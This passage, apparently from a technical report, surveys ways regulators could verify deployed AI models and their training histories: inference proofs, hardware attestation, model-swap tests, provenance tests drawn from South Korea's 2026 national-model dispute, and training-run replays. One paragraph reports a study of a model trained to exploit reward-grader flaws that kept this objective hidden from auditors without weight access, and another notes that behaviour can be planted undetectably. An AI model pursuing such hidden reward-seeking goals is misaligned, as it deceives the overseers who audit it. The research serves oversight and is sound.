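If every answer came with a proof, users could verify the link to the deployed model by comparing the commitment in each proof with the one the regulator had examined. Proofs currently take so much computation that few providers would agree to this. South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer immediately and prove an answer later only if someone challenges it. Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model for 10% of its answers and can't prove those. A regulator who challenged 44 answers at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them, since 0.9^44 is just under 0.01.

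Such a challenge shows that the provider has the committed model and that this model can give the answer. As South and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the provider used this model to give the original answer. A cheaper model would often give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and the provider could then pass the challenge by running the committed model afterwards. Long answers are therefore more informative to challenge.

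The provider can also prove only part of a run. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider commits to the intermediate results at every boundary between blocks of the model before learning which blocks it must prove. The verifier can ask for more blocks later, up to all of them. According to Song, the largest test covered 5 of the 163 blocks of Llama 2 70B and took 1,259 seconds. Only three of the five were chosen at random from the interior of the model. Such a test would be good at detecting a completely different model, because nearly every block would be wrong, but a provider that had altered one interior block would have only about a 2% chance of being caught.

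*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) relies on a similar idea at the level of single neurons. Each neuron's value depends on the weights and the neurons that feed it, so a verifier can check a few neurons separately. The method assumes that if two models behave very differently, the weights of one can't reproduce many of the values inside the other. This assumption is based on the properties of trained networks, and it may not cover slight changes to a provider's model.

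### Attestation

A trusted execution environment, the protected part of a chip that can sign statements about what it runs, can make this link with much less computation. The chip hashes the software at startup, and the software hashes the weights when it loads them. The chip then signs both hashes and a new public key, whose matching private key exists only inside the protected area. A user's program checks the signature and encrypts the question with the public key, so only the attested machine can read and answer it.

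The attestation covers the floating-point program that runs, so it doesn't require a whole-number copy. It can also cover claims about a secret architecture. A regulator and a developer could agree on a short program that reads the model's description and weights, counts the parameters, checks for routers, and outputs only the totals and a hash of the files. The chip would sign the result. Any server that later attested to the same hash would be running a model with those properties. A developer could still use padding, but only to make the model look larger.

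An auditor could run its tests in the same way. The developer would load the weights, the auditor would send encrypted questions, and the machine would release only the score and the hash. The developer couldn't train on the questions because it would never see them, and the auditor couldn't copy the weights.

The overhead is small, and far less than that of a cryptographic proof. Song cites measurements by Cai and colleagues (2025) in which an Nvidia H100 chip processed 2.9% fewer tokens per second when handling 64 requests at once and 15.4% fewer when handling a single request.

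In return, the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have broken several commercial trusted execution environments, and in some cases extracted the keys that sign attestations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also point out that a few companies own the technology, which would be a serious drawback for an agreement between states that don't trust one another's suppliers. Song notes that attestation on Nvidia's chips doesn't cover other companies' chips, such as Google's TPUs.

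Developers have their own reasons to adopt this hardware, which Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents as a way to protect model weights and users' data. But a system can protect the weights without revealing which weights they are, so a regulator would also need the attestation to include a hash of the weights, and users or auditors would have to check it. Otherwise, a provider could keep one attested server for the regulator and send everyone else to ordinary ones.

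### Statistical tests for swapped models

A verifier without proofs or special hardware can compare answers using a two-sample test. It asks the genuine model and the public service the same questions many times and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. It then randomly shuffles the answers between the sets thousands of times to find how large a difference would arise by chance. If the real difference is larger than in 99% of the shuffles, the verifier concludes that the models differ, with a 1% risk of a false alarm.

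The test becomes much harder if the provider swaps the model only some of the time. Suppose the genuine model answers "7" to a question 60% of the time and a cheaper model does so 40% of the time. If the provider always uses the cheaper model, about 90 answers are enough to detect it nine times out of ten, assuming the verifier knows the 60% figure exactly and accepts a 1% false alarm rate. If the provider uses the cheaper model for only a fifth of requests, the share of "7" falls only to 56%. The difference is a fifth as large, so the test needs 25 times as many answers, or about 2,200.

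Model equality testing, a method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), compares whole distributions of answers and needs reference samples from the genuine model. Song, citing Cai and colleagues, reports that the method fails when the provider substitutes 20% or fewer of the answers.

For a secret model, an auditor would have to collect the reference samples during an inspection, while it had access to the committed weights. It would have to keep the questions secret afterwards, because a provider that recognised them could answer with the genuine model and pass the test. It would also have to record the sampling settings and hidden instructions, because a provider that had honestly changed its system prompt might otherwise fail.

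Auditors who hold the weights can run stronger checks. They can repeat the model's calculation for a given answer and compare the internal values, or check whether the tokens are the ones the model would have chosen with the same random seed. Song reports that a method called DiFR scores above 0.999 at telling genuine answers from those of a model compressed to four bits per weight, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another method, TOPLOC, requires recording only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A regulator with full access could use such methods to monitor a service with little overhead, but would need to see the text of the conversations.

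None of these tests can distinguish a model from a padded version of itself, so the regulator has to examine the model's architecture first. The tests can then confirm that the service still behaves like the examined model.

### Services with several models and frequent updates

A commercial service often uses more than one network. It may use a small model to decide which larger model should answer, another to filter the result and a third to summarise the chain of thought for the user. Suppose a service contains a dense model with 90 billion parameters, another with 8 billion and a filter with 3 billion. The claim "at most 100 billion parameters" is true of each model but false of the service, which has 101 billion in total.

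The regulator therefore has to decide what belongs to "the architecture". One reasonable boundary would include every component that can change the text a user receives, such as the filter, but not a draft model used only for speed. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them and replaces the ones it rejects. If the check is done correctly, the answers have the same probabilities as if the main model had worked alone. A provider that skips the check serves the small model's text. Song lists this among the likely ways to cheat, along with routing requests to a cheaper model when the service is busy.

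Dense models can also be combined into something like a mixture of experts. A service that sends each question to one of eight dense models uses only a fraction of its parameters on any token, although its router chooses once per question instead of once per token in every layer. If a rule treated mixtures of experts differently from dense models, the regulator would have to decide which category this service belonged to.

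A developer could make such claims testable by publishing a manifest that lists a commitment for each component and the rules that connect the components. Song's commitment for a single model includes the number formats, tokenization, hidden prompts, sampling rule and stopping conditions. It doesn't cover text from other models, such as reasoning summaries or the output of separate filters, so each of those models would need its own commitment.

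Updates are manageable if the manifest keeps the architecture, weights and system prompt separate. Providers may change the system prompt often, but this doesn't change the architecture, so the earlier evidence about the architecture remains valid. New weights require a new commitment, which took Song about 11 minutes for a model with 4 billion parameters. The developer would also have to show that the new weights fit the declared architecture.

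Some proof systems require a new commitment even if the model hasn't changed. According to Solberg, FlashProve hides the weights for at most 688,127 batches of proofs per commitment. At 24 windows of text per batch, that is about 16.5 million windows. A service that proved a million one-window requests a day would reach that limit in less than 17 days, and would then have to show that the next commitment contained the same model.

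## What finished weights reveal about how a model was trained

In January 2026, the South Korean government had to decide whether several companies had trained their AI models from scratch. The Ministry of Science and ICT was running a competition to develop national foundation models, large general-purpose models that the country could use without depending on foreign suppliers. Five teams took part in the first round, and models adapted from foreign ones did not qualify. A critic accused one team, Upstage, of copying a Chinese model's weights. The ministry dropped another, Naver Cloud, for reusing part of a different Chinese model.

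### What the ministry required

Digital Today reported that the ministry's guidance defined an eligible model as a domestic one for which the team had done everything from design to pre-training. According to the Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, a team could use open-source tools but had to train the model end to end from scratch, with its own architecture, data and learning process. It also had to control the model without outside licensing constraints and comply with open-source licences.

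Naver Cloud's benchmark scores were high enough to keep it in the competition, but its model used an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family and kept the encoder's trained weights. An encoder turns images and other media into numbers a language model can use. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team using an existing open model should have completely reset the weights and rebuilt them with data it had secured independently. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and had made little use of Qwen's. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026), the ministry did not consider this explanation because Naver submitted it after the evaluation had begun.

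Naver did not deny using the encoder, so nobody needed a statistical test to settle the facts. The dispute was about whether one borrowed component disqualifies a whole model. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the ministry should reconsider making "from scratch" the core of its standard. He cared about whether a team had the rights and control to modify and run the model independently. A testable claim of training from scratch would at least have to list the components it covers.

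### The accusation against Upstage

On 1 January, Seok-hyun Ko, the head of the start-up Psionic AI, claimed on GitHub that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The claim was based on similarities in the two models' normalisation-layer weights, tokenizers, structure and code. The next day, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, presented training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government. The briefing drew about 2,000 simultaneous viewers online, according to Digital Today.

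Kim argued that a developer who trains from scratch may borrow ideas about architecture but not trained weights. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges borrowing ideas of this kind. The model sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, plus one expert that every token uses, and Upstage chose this layout to stay close to GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Upstage departed from GLM-4.5 in some ways, such as leaving out the dense layers at the start. Solar Open and GLM-4.5 would therefore have had a similar structure whether or not Upstage had copied any weights.

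The tokenizers, which divide text into tokens, were also weak evidence. Kim said the two vocabularies shared about 80,000 tokens, or 41% of Solar Open's 196,000, whereas tokenizers of the same family usually overlap by more than 70%. But the same 80,000 tokens are about 53% of the other model's 150,000, so the percentage depends on which vocabulary is the denominator. A new tokenizer also doesn't prove the weights are new, because a developer can fit a new vocabulary to old layers and continue training.

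Ten outside specialists reviewed every team's technical report and training logs for the ministry, according to The Korea Times, and Upstage advanced to the second round. Some evaluators criticised Upstage for not crediting open-source models properly, but the ministry did not disqualify it for this. Reviewing logs is a useful but limited check because the developer writes them. The logs become much stronger evidence if someone repeats part of the training they record.

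The technical report's figures also allow a rough check of whether Upstage had enough computing power to train the model from scratch. Upstage planned to train on 20 trillion tokens in three months, using 480 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and the model uses 12 billion parameters per token. By the usual formula, training would take 6 × 12 billion × 20 trillion, or about 1.4 × 10^24, operations. Over 90 days, each chip would have to perform about 390 trillion operations per second. That is less than the 490 trillion in the European Commission's example for the older H100, so Upstage had enough computing power, though this doesn't show that it trained the model from scratch.

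For the second round, the ministry planned to keep the same mix of benchmarks, expert review and user tests. It also said it would consult academics and companies on how to grade and score the "from scratch" criterion, which suggests that it no longer saw the criterion as simply pass or fail.

### Why the normalisation layers misled

After rescaling a list of numbers, a normalisation step multiplies each one by a learned weight. These weights usually start at 1 and often stay positive. The accusation compared them by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists a and b point in the same direction:

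cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in exactly the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. Any two lists of numbers close to 1 point in nearly the same direction, so they score highly even if they are unrelated. For example, the lists (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Subtracting each list's average first removes what all such lists have in common, and the similarity falls to −0.13.

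Kim made this point at the briefing, where he called the similarity a statistical illusion. He also said that the disputed weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model, which is consistent with the published architecture. With the usual two normalisation steps in each of 48 layers and one more at the end, each with 4,096 weights, the total is 397,312 weights out of 102.6 billion.

But Kim also said that the remaining 99.9996% of Solar Open was completely different from other models, which doesn't follow from the small size of the disputed part. That shows only that the accusation rested on a very small part of the model. Checking whether the rest was new would require comparing the other weights and knowing how similar two unrelated models normally are.

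### How a sound test of derivation works

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the evidence has to overturn. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), the null hypothesis is that two models started from separate random weights. The tester then needs a statistic that measures how similar the models are, and a way to calculate the p-value, which is how often unconnected models would be at least that similar. A tester who declares two models related only when the p-value is 0.01 or less will wrongly link one unconnected pair in a hundred.

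Zhu and colleagues calculate the p-value from a symmetry in neural networks. Reordering the units inside a feed-forward step, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's answers. Random starting weights are equally likely in any order, and ordinary training methods treat all the units alike. Training is therefore just as likely to produce a copy of the model with its units shuffled as the original.

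The simplest version of the test has four steps:

1. Measure the similarity between the weights of model 1 and model 2.
2. Shuffle the units of model 1 and measure again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, say 99.
4. Count how many shuffled copies are at least as similar to model 2 as the original was, add one, and divide by 100.

If model 2 is a fine-tuned version of model 1, unit 57 in one still resembles unit 57 in the other. Shuffling destroys this match, so the original order gives a closer match than all 99 shuffled copies, and the p-value is 0.01. For unconnected models, the original order matches no better than any other. The same comparison shows the problem with the normalisation weights. Every possible reordering of the first list in the example above has a cosine similarity between 0.98 and 1.00 with the second, so 0.99 is not unusual.

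To obtain much smaller p-values without millions of shuffles, Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other. They then calculate how closely the pairing follows the original numbering and combine the results from all the layers. They tested the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with Meta's Llama 7B architecture. For all 69 pairs of related models, the p-values were too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. One of these models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

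The false-positive rate is exact whatever data the developers used, as long as one of the two models meets the assumptions about random starting weights and ordinary training. An accuser who trained that model doesn't need to trust the other developer. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and dataset but different starting weights and data order, the test correctly found no connection.

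A developer who wants to hide the connection between two models can defeat this version by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which relies on many feed-forward steps having two tables of weights whose units must stay in the same order. It pairs up the two models' units once for each table and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling the units changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. The test detected the connection even after the researchers replaced individual feed-forward layers of a Llama 2 derivative with new ones trained from scratch.

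This second test does not give exact p-values, although its results on 141 pairs of unconnected models were distributed as p-values should be. It works on models with different architectures and can identify which parts are related. Zhu and colleagues used it to find which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were used by Meta to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 models. A ministry could use it to look for borrowed components that a developer had not disclosed.

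### Testing a model through its answers

A regulator that can't read a model's weights might still be able to tell from what the model remembers whether it derives from another model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. The original developer lists its training examples in the order it used them and measures the probability the suspect model gives to each. If later examples tend to get higher probabilities, the suspect model probably derives from that training run.

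Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so an independent model's results should not correlate with this order except by chance. This again makes the false-positive rate exact. The effect is small, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1 on unmodified models, but a large sample makes it detectable. With a million examples, a chance correlation would typically be about 0.001, so one of 0.01 would be ten times the usual size. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the researchers also subtract an unconnected model's log-probabilities to reduce this noise.

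The test covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. All but six had p-values of about 10^-8 or less. In the three weakest results, the fine-tuning that helped the model evade the test also made it much worse at predicting ordinary text. The method also works when an interface returns only text, since the tester can estimate the probabilities from the model's replies.

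The main obstacle is that the tester needs the original developer's training data in the order it was used. Testing the accusation against Upstage would have required Zhipu's data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer who won't disclose everything could release the order of a harmless subset, such as the Wikipedia articles.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compares the models' mistakes without using the training data. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong in the same way and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. If the suspect model makes the same mistakes, that counts as evidence of a connection. The tester needs the source model's scores for each option, but only text from the suspect model.

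In a test on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. Four earlier methods detected 7% to 19% at the same false-positive rate. Much of this difference came from the format of the questions. When the testers gave all the models plain text without chat templates, the best earlier method detected 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%.

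The 1% was measured on a particular collection of models. One per cent of 672 unrelated pairs is only six or seven pairs, so the threshold depends on very few cases and might be wrong for a new model family. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the suspect model's developer hasn't tried to evade the test, and they warn against using the score as the sole basis for enforcement.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, limit the chance of the opposite error, missing a true ancestor. Their program compares a model's answers with those of many candidate ancestors and tests whether any candidate is unusually close. If so, it adds the closest one to a list of suspected ancestors and repeats the test on the rest until no remaining candidate stands out. They collected 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. In a test with two true ancestors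 among 50 candidates, they set the program to find both at least 95% of the time. It found both 96% of the time and listed an average of 2.1 models.

That is a good result for a first screening, which is what Qiu and colleagues intend. But the guarantee covers only ancestors wrongly left off the list, not unrelated models wrongly put on it. The program tests whether all the candidates are equally close to the model, and even unrelated candidates can differ in how close they are. With enough questions, it could list an unrelated model that was slightly closer only because its developer had used similar data.

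### Unrelated models can look alike

Training on similar data makes two models look much more alike. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave 32 open models 250 prompts and compared each model's 20 most likely next tokens, read from a layer near the output. A score of 1 means that two models had the same 20 tokens for every prompt. The second column subtracts the overlap that two models have even on different prompts.

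| Relationship between the models | Average score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate starting weights | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented connection | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that shared only training data scored at least as high on similarity as a model and its fine-tuned descendant. A high score could therefore mean inherited weights or a shared dataset, and only inherited weights would contradict a claim of training from scratch. For five models with a known parent, the method ranked the parent first once and second four times among 33 candidates. It can identify a family of models more reliably than the exact parent.

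Comparing models' internal activity can also make unrelated models look related. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, examined a common measure of whether two models represent the same set of texts in similar ways. With 200 samples, each represented by 8,192 numbers, two sets of random noise scored 0.976 out of 1. A correction for small samples reduced this to 0.001. But seven unrelated language models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 after the correction, and an earlier method takes only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated. Replacing the trained weights with random ones lowered the average from 0.69 to 0.46, so training itself seems to make models more alike.

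These findings don't undermine the tests by Zhu and colleagues or Kuditipudi and colleagues, which look for traces of a particular random event, either the starting weights or the order of the data. Two developers working independently can train models with similar knowledge, but they won't draw the same random numbers. The less exact methods have to rely on how unrelated models have behaved in the past.

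Even a sound test may not show which model came first, because most measures of similarity give the same result in both directions. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a third model from the same family. Suppose a parent's weights are at (0, 0) on a map, and two developers fine-tune it to (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. From the child at (1, 0), the directions to the parent and the other child are 45 degrees apart, so their similarity is 0.71. The parent is therefore probably the model from which the directions to the other two are least similar. In a collection of 176 models from 16 families, this rule correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of cases. It works only if the tester already knows that the models are related and has a suitable third one.

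### Three possible verdicts

A regulator who tests whether a model was derived from another can show that it was, but failing to find derivation does not prove that the model was trained independently.

"Derivation shown" means that the evidence is too strong to attribute to chance, for instance a p-value of 10^-8 from a test whose assumptions hold. This finding shows that the models share starting weights or part of a training run. Both might descend from a third model, so the regulator may also need evidence of which model, if either, came from the other. Derivation isn't misconduct in itself, since many licences allow it.

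A test that finds no evidence of derivation may simply have been too weak to detect it. Stemma, for example, missed about one related pair in eight at the 1% threshold. The developer might also have shuffled the units or trained the model to avoid the tell-tale mistakes. A negative result also covers only the models that the regulator compared. A high p-value for Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air would have been evidence against the accusation that Upstage derived one from the other, but Upstage could still have started from another model, possibly an unpublished one.

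Comparing finished weights cannot prove that a model was trained independently, because the comparison would have to rule out every possible ancestor, and because different training histories can produce the same weights. Under the South Korean criterion, teams nevertheless had to show that they had reset the weights and retrained them. Derivation tests could disqualify a team under this rule, but a team would need evidence about the training run itself to show that it had complied.

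The tests also rely on a narrow definition of "independent". Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent if it started from its own random weights, even if its developer trained it entirely on another model's answers. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data for Solar Open, partly with machine-learning models. Whether this is compatible with "data secured independently" depends on which models Upstage used and what the ministry meant, and a test for inherited weights can't determine either.

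### Traces of data, phases and objectives

Weights can reveal more than ancestry, including which dataset a model was trained on. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, trained some versions on a dataset called the Pile and others on a copy with duplicate documents removed. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped belongs to the second group. When Kuditipudi and colleagues compared the model with the order of the training data for each version, they found strong evidence that its developers had used the original dataset (p = 10^-60). Outsiders could refute this published claim about training data only because the developers had also published the exact order of the data.

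The same test can detect earlier phases of training. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested two final OLMo models for the data order of their first training pass. One model had since trained on 544 billion more tokens and the other on 2.3 trillion. They detected the order in both, with p-values below 10^-10 and 10^-4, though the second result took four times as many query tokens. In small models that they trained for ten passes, they detected many of the earlier passes but not all. The test can therefore support a claim that a phase took place, but it can't rule one out.

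Finding out what a developer trained a model to do is harder, because the investigator may not know what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a language model about flaws in the automatic graders that developers use in reinforcement learning, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed the graders would reward. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the hidden objective, but the team that could only ask the model questions did not.

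This is encouraging evidence for full access, but it doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough. The successful teams could search the training data for an explanation of the odd behaviour they found. A regulator would have to get that data from the developer, who could leave out the revealing documents.

An investigator who has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can instead study what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the same unrelated text through models from before and after fine-tuning, and subtracted one set of internal values from the other. When they added this difference to a model's internal values as it generated text, the output resembled the fine-tuning data. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted the weights instead, and found that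 the directions in which they changed most corresponded to newly learned behaviours.

These methods work best when the fine-tuning is narrow. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces, and commercial developers usually train on broad mixtures. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can also plant behaviour in some kinds of model so that no practical examination of the weights will detect it.

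Comparing the final weights with an earlier checkpoint is also weak evidence for a claim such as "no reinforcement learning phase". The comparison can show that the weights changed and give some idea of what the model learned, but supervised fine-tuning on well-chosen answers can teach much the same behaviour as reinforcement learning. The developer also chooses which earlier checkpoint to hand over. If it supplied one from after reinforcement learning and called it the base model, the difference between the two sets of weights would not include the changes made in that phase.

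## Checking a training run from its records

A verifier can't tell from the finished weights whether a developer left out a phase of training, but might be able to tell from detailed records. A training transcript is a record from which someone else could repeat parts of a run. It contains the starting weights, the program and its settings, the data in the order the developer used it, and checkpoints saved along the way. In a replay, a verifier repeats a recorded part of the run and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two clearly disagree, something in the record is wrong.

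### How a replay works

An earlier example had a model with a single weight, which moved halfway towards the average of each batch. Its transcript might look like this:

| Step | Weight before | Batch | Recorded weight after | Result of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2, 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1, 4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5, 6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The developer supplies every column except the last, which the verifier works out. In step 3, moving halfway from 3.5 to the batch average of 2.5 gives 3.0, so the recorded batch can't have produced the recorded 4.5. The developer might have swapped one batch, or trained for another thousand steps and left those steps out of the record. Step 4 starts from the recorded 4.5 and passes, so a verifier who replayed only steps 1, 2 and 4 would find nothing wrong.

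For a real model, the procedure might be:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the program, the starting weights, the data and the order of the data.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the optimiser's internal state. It commits to all of them when the run ends.
3. The verifier chooses some of the intervals at random.
4. For each one, the developer reveals the checkpoints at both ends and the batches in between.
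5. The verifier checks these against the commitments, repeats the training and compares the results.

The verifier has to choose which intervals to check after the developer has committed to its records, because a developer that knew the choice in advance could falsify only the other intervals.

A verifier that trusts a training transcript can use it to answer many regulatory questions. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) mentions the total compute used, the content of the training data and the fraction of steps that used reinforcement learning. These answers apply to the deployed model only if its weights match the last checkpoint in the transcript. A transcript also can't show that the developer carried out no other runs.

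### How many steps to repeat

If a fraction f of the steps is false and the verifier replays k steps at random, its chance of catching at least one false step is

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of steps that are false | Chance of detection with 300 replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 0.3% | About 300,000 |

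The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula, so if a given fraction of updates was falsified, 300 replays are as likely to catch it in a run of a million updates as in a run of ten thousand. Replays are likely to catch a developer that falsified much of its record, but not one that falsified very little. Falsifying 0.001% of a million updates would mean falsifying ten, and if each batch contained 4 million tokens, those ten batches could hold hundreds of novels. Random replays are therefore much better evidence that a developer trained mostly on a stated dataset than that it never trained on particular books.

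Storage makes the problem harder. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, not counting the optimiser's state. Saving it after each of a million updates would take 200 petabytes. Saving it after every thousandth update would take only 200 terabytes, but each replay would then have to repeat a thousand updates. Replaying 300 of the thousand intervals would take 30% of the original run's computation, compared with 0.03% for 300 single updates.

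### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed a replay test to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check the work of computers that share a training job. The developer logs checkpoints, settings, and which examples it used in each batch, with a hash of the data. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives a compact definition of a valid log, in which every step satisfies

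d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ denotes the weights before the step, xᵢ the batch, g the update rule, d a measure of distance and ε the tolerance. Repeating the step must give weights within ε of the recorded weights, as measured by d.

In this scheme, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and replays the intervals with the largest movements in each pass through the data, rather than choosing intervals at random. Jia and colleagues argue that honest updates tend to be small, so a forger's shortcuts are likely to be among the largest. This helps when a developer hides a whole phase of training in one gap between checkpoints, which random replays are likely to miss.

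A developer could try to avoid this by dividing the hidden change into many small steps and declaring a very low learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each update. The recorded and replayed movements would then both be tiny, so they might differ by less than the tolerance. The verifier would have to reject implausible settings as well as incorrect results.

The scheme also tests claims about where training started. A developer that started from an existing model must provide a valid log for that model too, and so on back to random weights. For a model trained from scratch, the verifier uses a standard statistical test to check whether each layer's starting weights fit the declared random distribution. In two small image-recognition networks, the weights failed this test after an average of seven updates and one update respectively, when the networks were still barely better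 than guessing. The test would therefore catch someone who presented ordinary trained weights as random ones. But it covers only the distribution of the values, so it might miss trained weights that someone had adjusted to fit that distribution. A verifier could avoid this problem by choosing the random seed itself and generating the starting weights from it.

Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the final weights to a plausible log would take at least as much work as training. Other researchers later published ways to make false logs that pass and take little computation to produce, including in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). The original analysis covered only particular cheating strategies, so nobody can put a reliable upper limit on the chance that a false log will pass. A proof-of-learning log is still evidence, but it lacks the soundness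 of a cryptographic proof.

### Transcripts for a regulator

Jia and colleagues wanted to stop someone from claiming credit for training without doing the work. A regulator faces a more capable cheater, because a developer that lies about its data has already paid for a full training run and may be willing to pay for another to support the lie.

Shavit's 2023 proposal addresses this situation, including when the developer is a government that has signed a treaty. Chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that explained each fingerprint. Shavit thought it plausible that nobody could find a second, false transcript leading to exactly the same weights, but he did not prove it. The match must be exact because, as the forgeries described earlier show, a verifier that accepts nearly the same weights may also accept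 a different dataset.

Shavit gives three reasons why the verifier can't simply repeat the whole run. The developer won't hand over its data and weights, the replay would use as much computation as the original, and the result probably wouldn't match exactly. His design therefore has the developer and the verifier do the check together, without giving the verifier direct access to the data.

The developer and verifier could replay the updates on a neutral cluster, a group of computers that both have inspected and neither controls alone. The developer would load the transcript, the verifier would load the replay program, and the cluster would output only whether each interval passed. For a run of 10^25 operations, replaying 0.03% of the updates would take about 1,700 chip-hours at the H100 speed in the European Commission's example. A few dozen chips could do that in a few days. If checkpoints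 were a thousand updates apart, each replay would cover a thousand updates, and the same number of replays would take about 1.7 million chip-hours. The cluster would then have to be closer in size to the data centre that trained the model. Both sides would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the machines, which may be difficult for rival states.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter standard than proof-of-learning. Under this stricter standard, a false transcript should fail even if the forger has as much computing power as it can realistically get. One of the paper's defences is to make the developer commit to the order of the data in advance. This blocks the forgeries described earlier, because a forger can't substitute batches once the order is fixed. A regulator can't use this defence if the developer trained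 the model without making this commitment.

Choi and colleagues also proposed a test that takes less computation and is based on memorisation. Because a language model's memorisation is strongest for its most recent training text, each checkpoint should be unusually good at predicting the batches that the transcript lists just before it. The verifier can measure this by running the checkpoints, without repeating any training.

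The test is better at confirming that the developer used the listed data than at detecting extra data, because a model trained on both listed and secret batches will still have memorised the listed ones. Two groups that built competing systems have reported this weakness. One found low detection rates for added data. The other tried small, targeted changes to the training of a language model and found that 86% had the intended effect while staying within the limits of a memorisation test.

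### Why honest replays differ

A replay can differ slightly from the original run even when the developer is honest. As with proofs of inference, the cause is rounding, which varies with the order in which a chip adds numbers. In training, the differences grow because each update starts from the slightly different weights left by the last one.

Jia and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network for 200 passes through its data, then repeated the run with the same starting weights, data order and settings. The distance between the two runs' final weights was about 95% of the distance between those of separately trained networks. When the researchers instead started each replay from a recorded checkpoint and repeated only one update, the difference was never more than about 0.1% of the distance between separately trained networks. A verifier therefore can't expect to reproduce a whole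 run, but can check short pieces of it.

One response is to make the calculation exactly repeatable. An exact match is a much better test because it leaves a cheater no tolerance to exploit. Standard software has settings for this, but they reduced the drift in the 200-pass experiment only to 57% of the distance between separate networks. They also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. In a larger network, they didn't reduce the drift at all. A verifier with the same chips and software as the developer may do better, as Suliman and colleagues found with small models, but it would have to keep that equipment for as long as it might want to inspect the run.

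Another way to get exact results is for the developer to record how its chips rounded each number, so that other chips can round the same way. These records are very large. The developers of a rival system calculated that this method would add 4.75 times as much computing as their own and need about 1,150 times as much storage, partly because they were training only a small part of a model, while the rounding records had to cover all of it.

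### OVIG: accepting a measured tolerance

That rival system is OVIG. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, designed it for companies that pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. Instead of eliminating the differences between honest replays, it measures how large they normally are and rejects anything larger:

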